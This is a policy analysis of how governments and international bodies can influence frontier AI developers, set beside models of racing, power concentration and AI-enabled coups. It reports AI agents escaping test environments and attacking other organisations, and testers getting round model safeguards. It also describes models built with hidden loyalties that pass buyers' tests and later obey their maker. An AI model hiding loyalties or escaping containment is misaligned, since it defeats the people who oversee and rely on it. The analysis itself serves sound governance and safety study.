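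None of this rules out a secret project, and Beijing has made it easier to start one by keeping researchers in the country and taking stakes in developers. The chips for such a project would be difficult to hide. Beijing decides whether the H200s in Hong Kong may enter mainland China, and sending most of them to a single developer would be the strongest sign yet of central direction.

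## What other governments and international bodies can influence

No government outside the United States and China has a leading developer under its control. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company. Other governments can still influence developers that want something they have, such as customers, money, electricity or skilled people. (The states that host chip suppliers have a stronger hand.)

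| Government | What it holds | A change in a developer's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Access to a large market | OpenAI added an age check and privacy choices to ChatGPT after Italy's data regulator blocked it in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Testing expertise | Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after British testers got round them, 2025 |
| Gulf states | Capital and energy | Anthropic took money from Qatar in 2025, having refused Saudi money a year earlier |
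| France | Researchers and nuclear power | Meta opened a laboratory in Paris in 2015, which later helped build the first Llama models |
| Canada | Researchers | DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton in 2017, but closed it in 2023 |
| India | Demand | OpenAI launched a cheaper ChatGPT plan there in 2025 |
| Japan | Demand | OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 for Japanese in 2024 |

Only the European and British examples changed how a developer protects people from its products. The others changed where a company worked, what it sold or whose money it took. In the last four rows, the companies were mostly responding to researchers and customers, not to government demands.

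Gulf money matters more because developers need so much capital. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without capital from the Middle East. He wanted investors who would have no say in the company. The Gulf states also have energy, but its value to developers depends partly on the US government. OpenAI's planned data centre in Abu Dhabi has plenty of power, but it can't operate without chips that need American export licences.

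### The European Commission's powers over models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Every developer must document its models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it for misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. These extra duties still apply if the developer publishes the model's weights, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

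The Commission's AI Office can act in several steps:

1. It can request documents and information.
2. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself.
3. It can tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of California's SB 53. The power to withdraw a model also goes further than anything in SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

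So far the Commission has taken only the first step. It sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered safety, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

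In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had broken into other organisations, whether the incidents had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. Both replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). The Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

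A court would have to decide whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, since it requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. If the courts reject the Commission's reading, the Act will be weakest against accidents like last summer's, which happened before release.

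Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has argued that companies shouldn't put systems on the market that they themselves call very dangerous, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. But the Commission isn't known to have tried to restrict GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had designated as critical in cybersecurity.

European law has still had some effect, even without a fine. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed a voluntary code of practice that gives developers a way to show they are complying. Meta refused to sign. In 2024 it had withheld some new Llama models from the EU because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. Developers can always withhold their models, so the EU's influence depends on its market being worth more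 than the cost of compliance. Enforcement also strains relations with the United States, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

### Testing without legal power

The UK's AI Security Institute can't demand access to a model or stop its release. Developers cooperate because its testers find problems the developers have missed. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described weaknesses in their safeguards that the institute had found and they had then fixed. One attack worked on many kinds of request, so Anthropic rebuilt the affected safeguard. The institute influenced the product, but Anthropic decided what to fix and could have released the model anyway.

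The institute has even less influence over Chinese developers. On 23 July 2026, it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the evaluators found the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. Moonshot was due to release the weights by 27 July, and neither body had any authority to delay the release.

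### Dependence on foreign models

The American export directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 worldwide, is central to Woodward and Rogoyski's argument about dependence. They divide the world into two "producer states", the United States and China, and "dependent states", which are all other countries, dependent to varying degrees. Advanced models are becoming useful for defending computer networks. Because a producer state can cut off access to them within days, a dependent state could lose part of its cyber defence.

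The danger is mostly in the future, because attackers still usually get in through unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services, but it is growing quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.

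Woodward and Rogoyski think that few states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, but that more could control how they run and deploy models and what data those models use. They recommend combining negotiated guarantees of access, domestic computing for running models, open-weight models as a backup, regional cooperation, investment in talent, and basic cybersecurity.

A guarantee of access is probably the weakest of these in a crisis, because the government that gives it can break it. Nobody can take back weights that a country has already downloaded, but running them takes a large, though affordable, amount of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter the weights would fill the memory of 20 H200 chips. Serving a whole government would take many more chips.

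The backup would also be noticeably worse than the best closed models, at least for cybersecurity. The British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20. On a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the full attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers might not get the same results.

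A country can also reduce its risk without owning any model. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute much of the near-term danger to poor containment, such as OpenAI's failure to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Any organisation that uses AI agents can limit which systems those agents can reach.

### A multinational developer

A more ambitious response is for countries to build a new frontier developer together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with significant AI skills and resources but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Its lead drafter, Charles Martinet, works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. The paper doesn't name the partnership's members. Its compute comparison uses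 the G7 countries other than the United States (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom), and its authors also include people from institutions in South Korea, Sweden and Spain.

Their main argument is that training has a high fixed cost. Ten countries training separate models would each pay that cost in full, whereas a partnership would pay it once. Each country would then pay for its own use.

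The six G7 countries other than the United States had computing clusters equivalent to about 79,000 H100s in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. Running at 40% of peak speed, the six countries' clusters could complete about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Repeating Grok 4's training would occupy all of them for about six months, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute it used. The EU also plans to have five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The partnership could therefore probably train a model comparable to the leading ones of 2025, but keeping up with newer models would be much harder.

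Abecassis and colleagues project these costs for the leading developer, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The projections assume that training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year and cluster costs by 1.9. They exclude researchers' pay and are not annual budgets, since a developer may need several runs a year. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the underlying cost data are unreliable. Korinek and Vipra assumed faster growth and extrapolated that a single run would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, which would pay for roughly one leading cluster in 2028.

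The proposal also relies on attracting researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China, so the partnership would have many people to approach. But this figure doesn't measure how many would accept, since it would include a French researcher who has lived in California for 20 years and has no wish to leave.

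Relying on American chips is a serious problem for a project meant to reduce dependence on the United States, and Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to them. The US government could refuse export licences once the partnership became a real competitor. It couldn't take back chips already installed in Europe or Japan, so members that bought early would have a few years of protection.

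Governments may also be too slow. The proposal cites Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as precedents, and would let appointed managers act quickly. But the members would first have to agree on who pays, where the main sites go and who may use the model. If negotiations took two years, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 28 points in that time at the recent rate. Mistral, which the proposal cites as evidence that a company can get close to the frontier with less money, was 16 months behind in April 2026.

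Countries could instead download open-weight models, which have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Abecassis and colleagues argue that national security agencies might stop developers from releasing the most capable models, and that the gap will grow if AI starts to automate AI research. These are good reasons to prepare an alternative, but they don't show that a partnership would keep up. For most countries, buying chips to run open models is the better first investment, and they could later use the same chips in a partnership.

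### Talks between the United States and China

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the first AI dialogue between their governments in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to UDN. Trump and Xi then agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and the two sides scheduled another dialogue for 27 November.

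The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power network and Beijing needed to know quickly whether it was an accident or a deliberate attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* thinks the channel's value depends on whether the agreed text defines an incident, and on who would be at each end of the line. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the American official might not know what had happened either.

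Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent later told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is less specific and says Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Neither government has published a way to check what the other does.

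Trump also said he and Xi both wanted reasonable AI rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*, although he has ruled out federal regulation at home. These talks matter more than most international meetings because both governments can already direct their developers. If they agreed to test models before release, each could enforce the agreement on its own companies. So far they have agreed mainly to keep talking, and the United States tightened its chip controls the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

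### The G7 and the United Nations

The G7 invited the heads of AI companies to its June 2026 meeting, giving them a chance to influence seven governments at once. The governments gained no new power over the companies, since any decision made there would still need national or EU law to bind a developer.

The G7 has had more effect through voluntary reporting. It agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since published reports on how they follow it. The reports make the companies' practices easier to compare, but a company faces no penalty for a poor report.

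China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue open to all member states. The panel can assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The dialogue may be the only regular meeting on AI open to countries with no frontier AI developer and a small market.

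The Security Council can impose binding duties on states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The Council therefore can't limit American or Chinese developers without the consent of the governments that already have legal authority over them.

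## Whether one developer could outgrow its rivals and governments

Governments can influence developers today partly because no developer could resist a major state determined to stop it. That might change if one company's AI became far better than everyone else's. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a company with a lead of only a few months could reach this position soon after AI takes over most AI research.

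### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, expects people to rely more and more on AI for protection from AI. Developers already use it to repair software flaws that other AI systems could exploit, and she thinks fraud, propaganda and armed drones may call for similar defences. People are then safe only if the defenders' AI is about as good as the attackers'. Her argument continues in five steps:

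1. The leading companies are close together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years.
2. One company automates its research slightly before the others, and its AI starts to improve AI much faster than people could.
3. The others are still only a few months behind, but the leader makes far more progress in those months than it used to.
4. Rival AI systems and human institutions can no longer protect anyone from the leader's AI. The police and the armed forces have to rely on that same AI for protection.
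5. The company now has power over the government. Its AI may obey the chief executive instead of public officials, or the company may keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

The argument holds even if the AI does exactly what its developer wants. Cotra doesn't predict this outcome. She thinks it depends heavily on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI improves and changes the world once it can do the work of human researchers.

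### What a three-month lead could become

Let *r* be the normal yearly rise in the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, *L* the leader's head start in years, and *s* the leader's average speed during that head start, as a multiple of the normal speed. When the second company reaches the point where the leader began to accelerate, the gap between them is

gap = r × L × s.

With a three-month head start at ten times normal speed, the leader makes 30 months of ordinary progress before its rival speeds up. At about 15 points a year, that is roughly 37 points. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at about 126 points and GPT-6 Astra at 167, so the gap would nearly equal the progress between those two models, which took three and a half years.

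The table gives the gap in points for other assumptions.

| Head start | Normal speed | 3 times normal | 10 times normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 | 3.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 months | 3.8 | 11.3 | 37.5 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 22.5 | 75 |

If the rival then accelerates in the same way, the gap stops growing unless the leader gets faster still. The rival stays three months behind throughout, and the danger comes from what the leader can do in that time.

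This calculation illustrates the argument but isn't a forecast, because nobody has measured a tenfold speed-up. It also assumes that every source of progress speeds up together. At the growth rates Korinek described, better methods supplied only about two-fifths of past growth in effective training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and more processing power supplied the rest. If AI made methods improve ten times faster while processing power grew at its usual rate, overall progress would be about 4.5 times faster and the gap would be 17 points instead of 37.

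No one knows how points on the index translate into power. A model 37 points above GPT-6 Astra might be able to design new weapons, or it might be excellent at programming and mathematics but still need years of laboratory work to build anything.

### How much AI speeds up research now

In an earlier post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones for automated AI research. AI reaches *adequacy* when it could make some progress, however slow, with no people involved. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when progress would speed up if the people left.

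Cotra compares today's AI agents to tractors, because farm yields would collapse without machines but the machines can't farm by themselves. She thought that agents left alone to do AI research would probably get stuck within weeks. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. On that rough schedule, the dangerous period would begin around 2030.

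*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, and some observers therefore think full automation is on its way. But experiments have given mixed results on how much the tools help. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* describes a 2025 trial by METR in which AI slowed down experienced software developers, and a newer one that suggests a speedup but has methodological problems. Both trials measured programming, which is only part of AI research, and the tools have improved a lot since the first.

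*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback directly. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and the strength of the whole loop depends on the product of these elasticities. If a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 5%, which then produces another 2.5%, and so on, the total gain levels off at about 20%. If each round produced a bigger gain than the one before, progress would keep accelerating by itself. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops aren't yet strong enough for that but are getting stronger.

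Scores on the Epoch index fit this finding, since even during the fast progress of winter 2025–26, they rose only about 1.5 times as fast as usual. At that speed, a three-month lead equals about five points, similar to the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 in July.

Google DeepMind has also set thresholds for AI that greatly accelerates AI research and for AI that automates it. Its model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds as not reached, according to the forecasting group FutureSearch (2026).

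None of this rules out rapid change in the next few years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives one researcher's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The estimate had recently risen from around 15% to a little under 30%, mainly because AI had become so good at large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. At those odds, a government would be unwise to plan as if full automation couldn't happen by then.

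### What could slow the leader or help its rivals

Automated researchers still need chips for their experiments. If experiments take up half the time of a research project and AI does everything else instantly, the project finishes only twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to learn much more from each experiment, or to find experiments that use less computing power. Automated researchers also run on chips themselves, which the company then can't use for experiments or customers.

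*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises two related problems. AI may generate ideas faster than anyone can reliably evaluate them, which could stall self-improvement or even make the systems worse. Each improvement may also need so many more resources than the last that the company can't keep up.

Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. If that remains true, OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble pulling far ahead without help, because they rent almost all of their compute. Google, which has its own chips and data centres, might be better placed than the two companies at the top of the index to build a very large lead.

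Theft could wipe out a developer's lead in a day. But the leader would keep improving its AI after the theft, and if it were working at ten times normal speed, it would make ten months of ordinary progress in the next month. The thief would soon fall behind again unless it had enough chips to put the stolen AI to work on its own research.

Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so rivals could learn a great deal from the leader's model once it was on sale, but nothing this way from a model the company used only internally. One of Cotra's proposals would require companies to sell any model they use themselves. This would keep the lead shorter, but it would also let criminals buy dangerous abilities, such as the hacking skills that OpenAI restricted in GPT-6 Astra. The company with the most chips would still have an advantage, because it could run the most copies.

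A company might also build its lead more slowly. RAND, an American research organisation, models competition between blocs based on how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. It looks for a "decisive economic advantage", a lead so self-reinforcing that rivals can't close it through policy or competition. Such a lead doesn't always require self-improving AI, because wide use and reinvestment can also widen the gap.

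That possibility makes having the best model less important. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on the same idea, points out that China is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale, so it could gain an advantage without leading in frontier models. The essay also suggests that rivals may catch up, because Britain's industrial advantages spread to other countries despite efforts to prevent it. DeepSeek showed that rivals could contest a lead in AI too, although they might not be able to if progress became much faster.

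The first three steps of Cotra's argument therefore depend mainly on the size of the speed-up. If AI makes research two or three times faster, a few months' lead is valuable, but rivals can probably still compete. If it makes research ten times faster, leaks and imitation would have to let rivals catch up within weeks.

### From a better model to power over a government

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for extreme power concentration: AI allows one actor or a small group to acquire great power, that power severely disempowers most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. A large lead in AI wouldn't by itself meet all three conditions.

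Under this definition, a company that earned enormous profits from a superior model wouldn't qualify if courts could still enforce the law against it and voters could still change the law. A president who used the same model to cancel elections and replace the army could qualify, even if rival models were nearly as good.

Turning a better model into this kind of power takes time, and people disagree about how much. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three views:

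- On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of automating its own research, and it then develops technologies within days or months that would have taken people centuries.
- On the slow view, AI must also automate chip factories, power plants and mines before progress really takes off, so the change takes several years.
- On the sceptical view, automated research speeds up science modestly or merely keeps it going at its old pace.

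If the fast view is right, a six-month lead could decide a war, because it might equal centuries of weapons research. If the slow view is right, outsiders would see the factories and power plants, and a government would have years to react. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could get much better at AI research without improving equally at other valuable work, in which case the leader would gain little extra power over anyone.

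The American government doesn't depend on one AI company today. The Pentagon could give up Claude because it had alternatives. For Cotra's scenario to happen, those alternatives would have to become nearly useless within a few months, and the Pentagon would have to keep using the leading company's model for its most important work anyway.

A government could also intervene before the company became too powerful. In June, an export directive made Anthropic switch off its two most advanced models for everyone. Officials can also find a developer's data centres, and the police can arrest its executives. The president would probably need an act of Congress to take over a company, but officials have faster ways to stop one.

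These powers are useful only if officials know what companies are doing, and outsiders can see little when a company keeps its best model internal. The White House's Super Intelligence Force gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI, which is longer than the three-month lead in the calculation above. Early warning about internal models would therefore be more useful than another power to use once a company is far ahead.

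Intervention might also just move the power to the government. Linch, a commenter replying to Cotra, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch could then control when developers release models and what goals they train into them. That would solve the problem of an unaccountable company but give the president far more power.

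### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers how a small group or a single person could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can leak plans, but AI could make those people unnecessary.

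The report describes three routes, and both company leaders and heads of state could use them.

| Route | A company leader could | A head of state could |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one person | Replace staff with AI that obeys only the chief executive | Replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the president |
| Hidden loyalties | Sell the army systems that pass its tests but later obey the company | Get a supplier to build the same thing for the president |
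| Exclusive access | Keep the best model inside the company and use it to plan, hack or design weapons | Classify the best model and limit it to a few allies |

Heads of state are best placed to use AI that is openly loyal to one person, because they already command the army and can claim that its AI should obey them. Opponents would see the change coming but might find it hard to object to any single step. A government could replace drone pilots with AI one year and police analysts the next, and give good reasons each time.

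Hidden loyalties would suit a company leader better, since the company trains the model. The danger grows once AI helps to build its successors, because a loyalty hidden in one model could pass to the next without anyone adding it again. A buyer would have to find behaviour that the developer had deliberately hidden. OpenAI struggled last summer to understand what its agents were doing, even though it was not trying to hide anything, which suggests that this would be hard.

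Even if a model is perfectly obedient, a few people with exclusive access to it could ask it how to defeat their opponents, who would have only an older model to help them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit models for hidden loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Using several suppliers is practical now, but this safeguard would be weakest in a fast takeoff, when only one supplier's AI might be good enough.

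Cotra proposes that companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them to do otherwise, and a third party to verify this. Her proposal would help against an obviously illegal order, but less against a leader who claimed to be acting legally, because somebody has to tell the model what the law means. Two federal courts have disagreed over the government's treatment of Anthropic, though under different statutes, and a crisis might not leave time for appeals.

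The loss of human cooperation would matter even without a coup. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that states have always needed soldiers, police officers and taxpayers, and so have had to bargain with them. A state that could project force with machines and collect its revenue from data centres might no longer have to bargain. Ball considers this kind of risk the largest and most serious in the long run.

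The same change could happen inside companies. In 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and got the board to reinstate the chief executive it had fired. If AI could do their work, such a threat would have little effect, even if the staff were trying to stop a dangerous project.

### Forecasts and a survey of foreign policy experts

There is no good way to calculate how likely this is. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate combines intuition with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive guesses.

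More than half of that probability comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. In the two most likely, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader total about 8%, mainly because a company would first have to get past its own government. The exact numbers deserve little weight, but the comparison seems reasonable because a head of government already commands an army and can silence the officials who might otherwise intervene.

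The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked a broader group how widely frontier AI would be distributed in 2035. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 100, with frontier AI remaining concentrated in two or three actors at one end and spreading to dozens at the other. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% leaned towards concentration and 54% towards wider distribution. These percentages include people who leaned only slightly to one side, but only 10% of respondents chose a score between 40 and 60.

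Brandt and Segal write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that the split probably reflects a disagreement about costs. One group expects better models to keep requiring more computing power, so that few can afford them, while the other expects new methods or chips to make frontier models cheaper. The two groups may also have meant different things by the spread of frontier AI.

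CFR collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, 237 of which covered every section. It recruited respondents by email from its members and a network of foreign policy institutes, so the results don't represent AI researchers or experts worldwide. Of those who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were at least 65 years old. Only 39% rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI.

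Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, the overall result would reverse, with about 57% expecting concentration.

Brandt and Segal write that almost 70% of respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, expected frontier AI laboratories to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. The question respondents answered was slightly different: which type of non-state actor would gain the most leverage from AI? Laboratories and large technology firms were a single option, and the main alternatives were armed groups, criminal networks and civil society. Respondents could choose that option without expecting laboratories to overpower a government.

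In a separate question, 75% of respondents expected non-state actors to gain leverage relative to states. But some added leverage is far short of the position Cotra describes, and the survey had no question about whether a single company could reach it. More than 60% thought nationalising a leading laboratory would concentrate frontier AI further.

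## Whether fewer developers would be safer

When several developers are close together, none of them can easily overpower the rest, but each has a reason to hurry. A company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Fewer developers might race less, but each would have more power. Researchers have modeled the race mathematically since at least 2013. Power is harder to model, and arguments about it rest mostly on judgment.

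### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; later papers usually cite the 2016 journal version) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

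A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at enmity 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the strongest leads the second by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety below *s* − *d*. Winning that way would be worth almost *s* − *d* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if

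s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which means s ≤ d / e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, d / e).

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.6 and lowers the risk to 40%. Anthropic's current policy follows a similar logic, since the company no longer promises to pause for safety unless it has a significant lead.

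Extra teams raise the risk because they tend to bring the top two closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and second-best of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). At enmity 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so

expected risk = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

That risk is two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five, matching the paper's general formula. With only one team the risk is zero, because a team without rivals gains nothing by neglecting safety.

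Real developers know less about one another than this. The table applies the paper's formulas to three assumptions about what teams know, again with capabilities between 0 and 1.

| Capabilities a team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
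| Every team's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues treat as a case where information is a hazard. Adding teams raises the risk in every row. But if every team knows all the capabilities, halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk as much as removing three of them. Reducing enmity might also be easier than merging companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include a promise by developers to share extreme profits from AI, which is one way to try to reduce enmity.

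More teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At enmity 0.5, with capabilities between 0 and 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. At this enmity, adding teams lowers the risk only when it is already below about 5%, so this result does little to weaken the case for fewer developers when the danger is high.

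The model leaves a lot out. The paper acknowledges some omissions: teams may differ in how hostile they are to their rivals, have uncertain information and have time to react to one another. Two other omissions matter more here. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, so a monopolist is perfectly careful. A real monopolist could be impatient, incompetent or under orders from a government. The model also considers only whether the AI is safe, not how the winner uses it, so it counts a safe AI as a success for the winner even if the winner uses it to become a dictator.

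### Later models of safety and competition

Some later models change who suffers from an accident. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers go through many rounds of work and can cut corners in each, but the risk falls on the developer that does so. This assumption fits a company ruined by a scandal better than a company that loses control of a dangerous AI.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) argue that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the industry spend more of it on speed rather than safety, which raises the risk. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation can help in some circumstances, but so can adding a competitor, if it is a cautious public developer.

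Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period after AI takes over the engineering side of AI research. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of commercial leadership, but it counts only its own share of the extra danger. Each company therefore accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the commercial prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is how strongly arriving early affects the odds of winning that prize. With Gan's inputs, the required reduction is 5.0% a month for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If one rule sets the pace for everyone, the required reduction equals the discount rate, 0.25% a month.

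The table shows what this does to the risk of catastrophe.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

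Gan fitted the model to the 75% in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results aren't forecasts and only the differences between rows are informative. Those differences suggest that a strict common rule would improve safety far more than removing one company would. But the rule would cut capability research to 0.06% of each company's compute and stretch the period to almost six years, and a government worried about China would probably not enforce it for that long. The milder rule is more plausible, but it is only slightly safer than having two companies race.

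One company acting alone reduces the risk much less. If one of the three slows to the strict rule's pace, the others slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57%. Open publication could in theory replace the rule, because no company could get ahead if they all published their findings immediately. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

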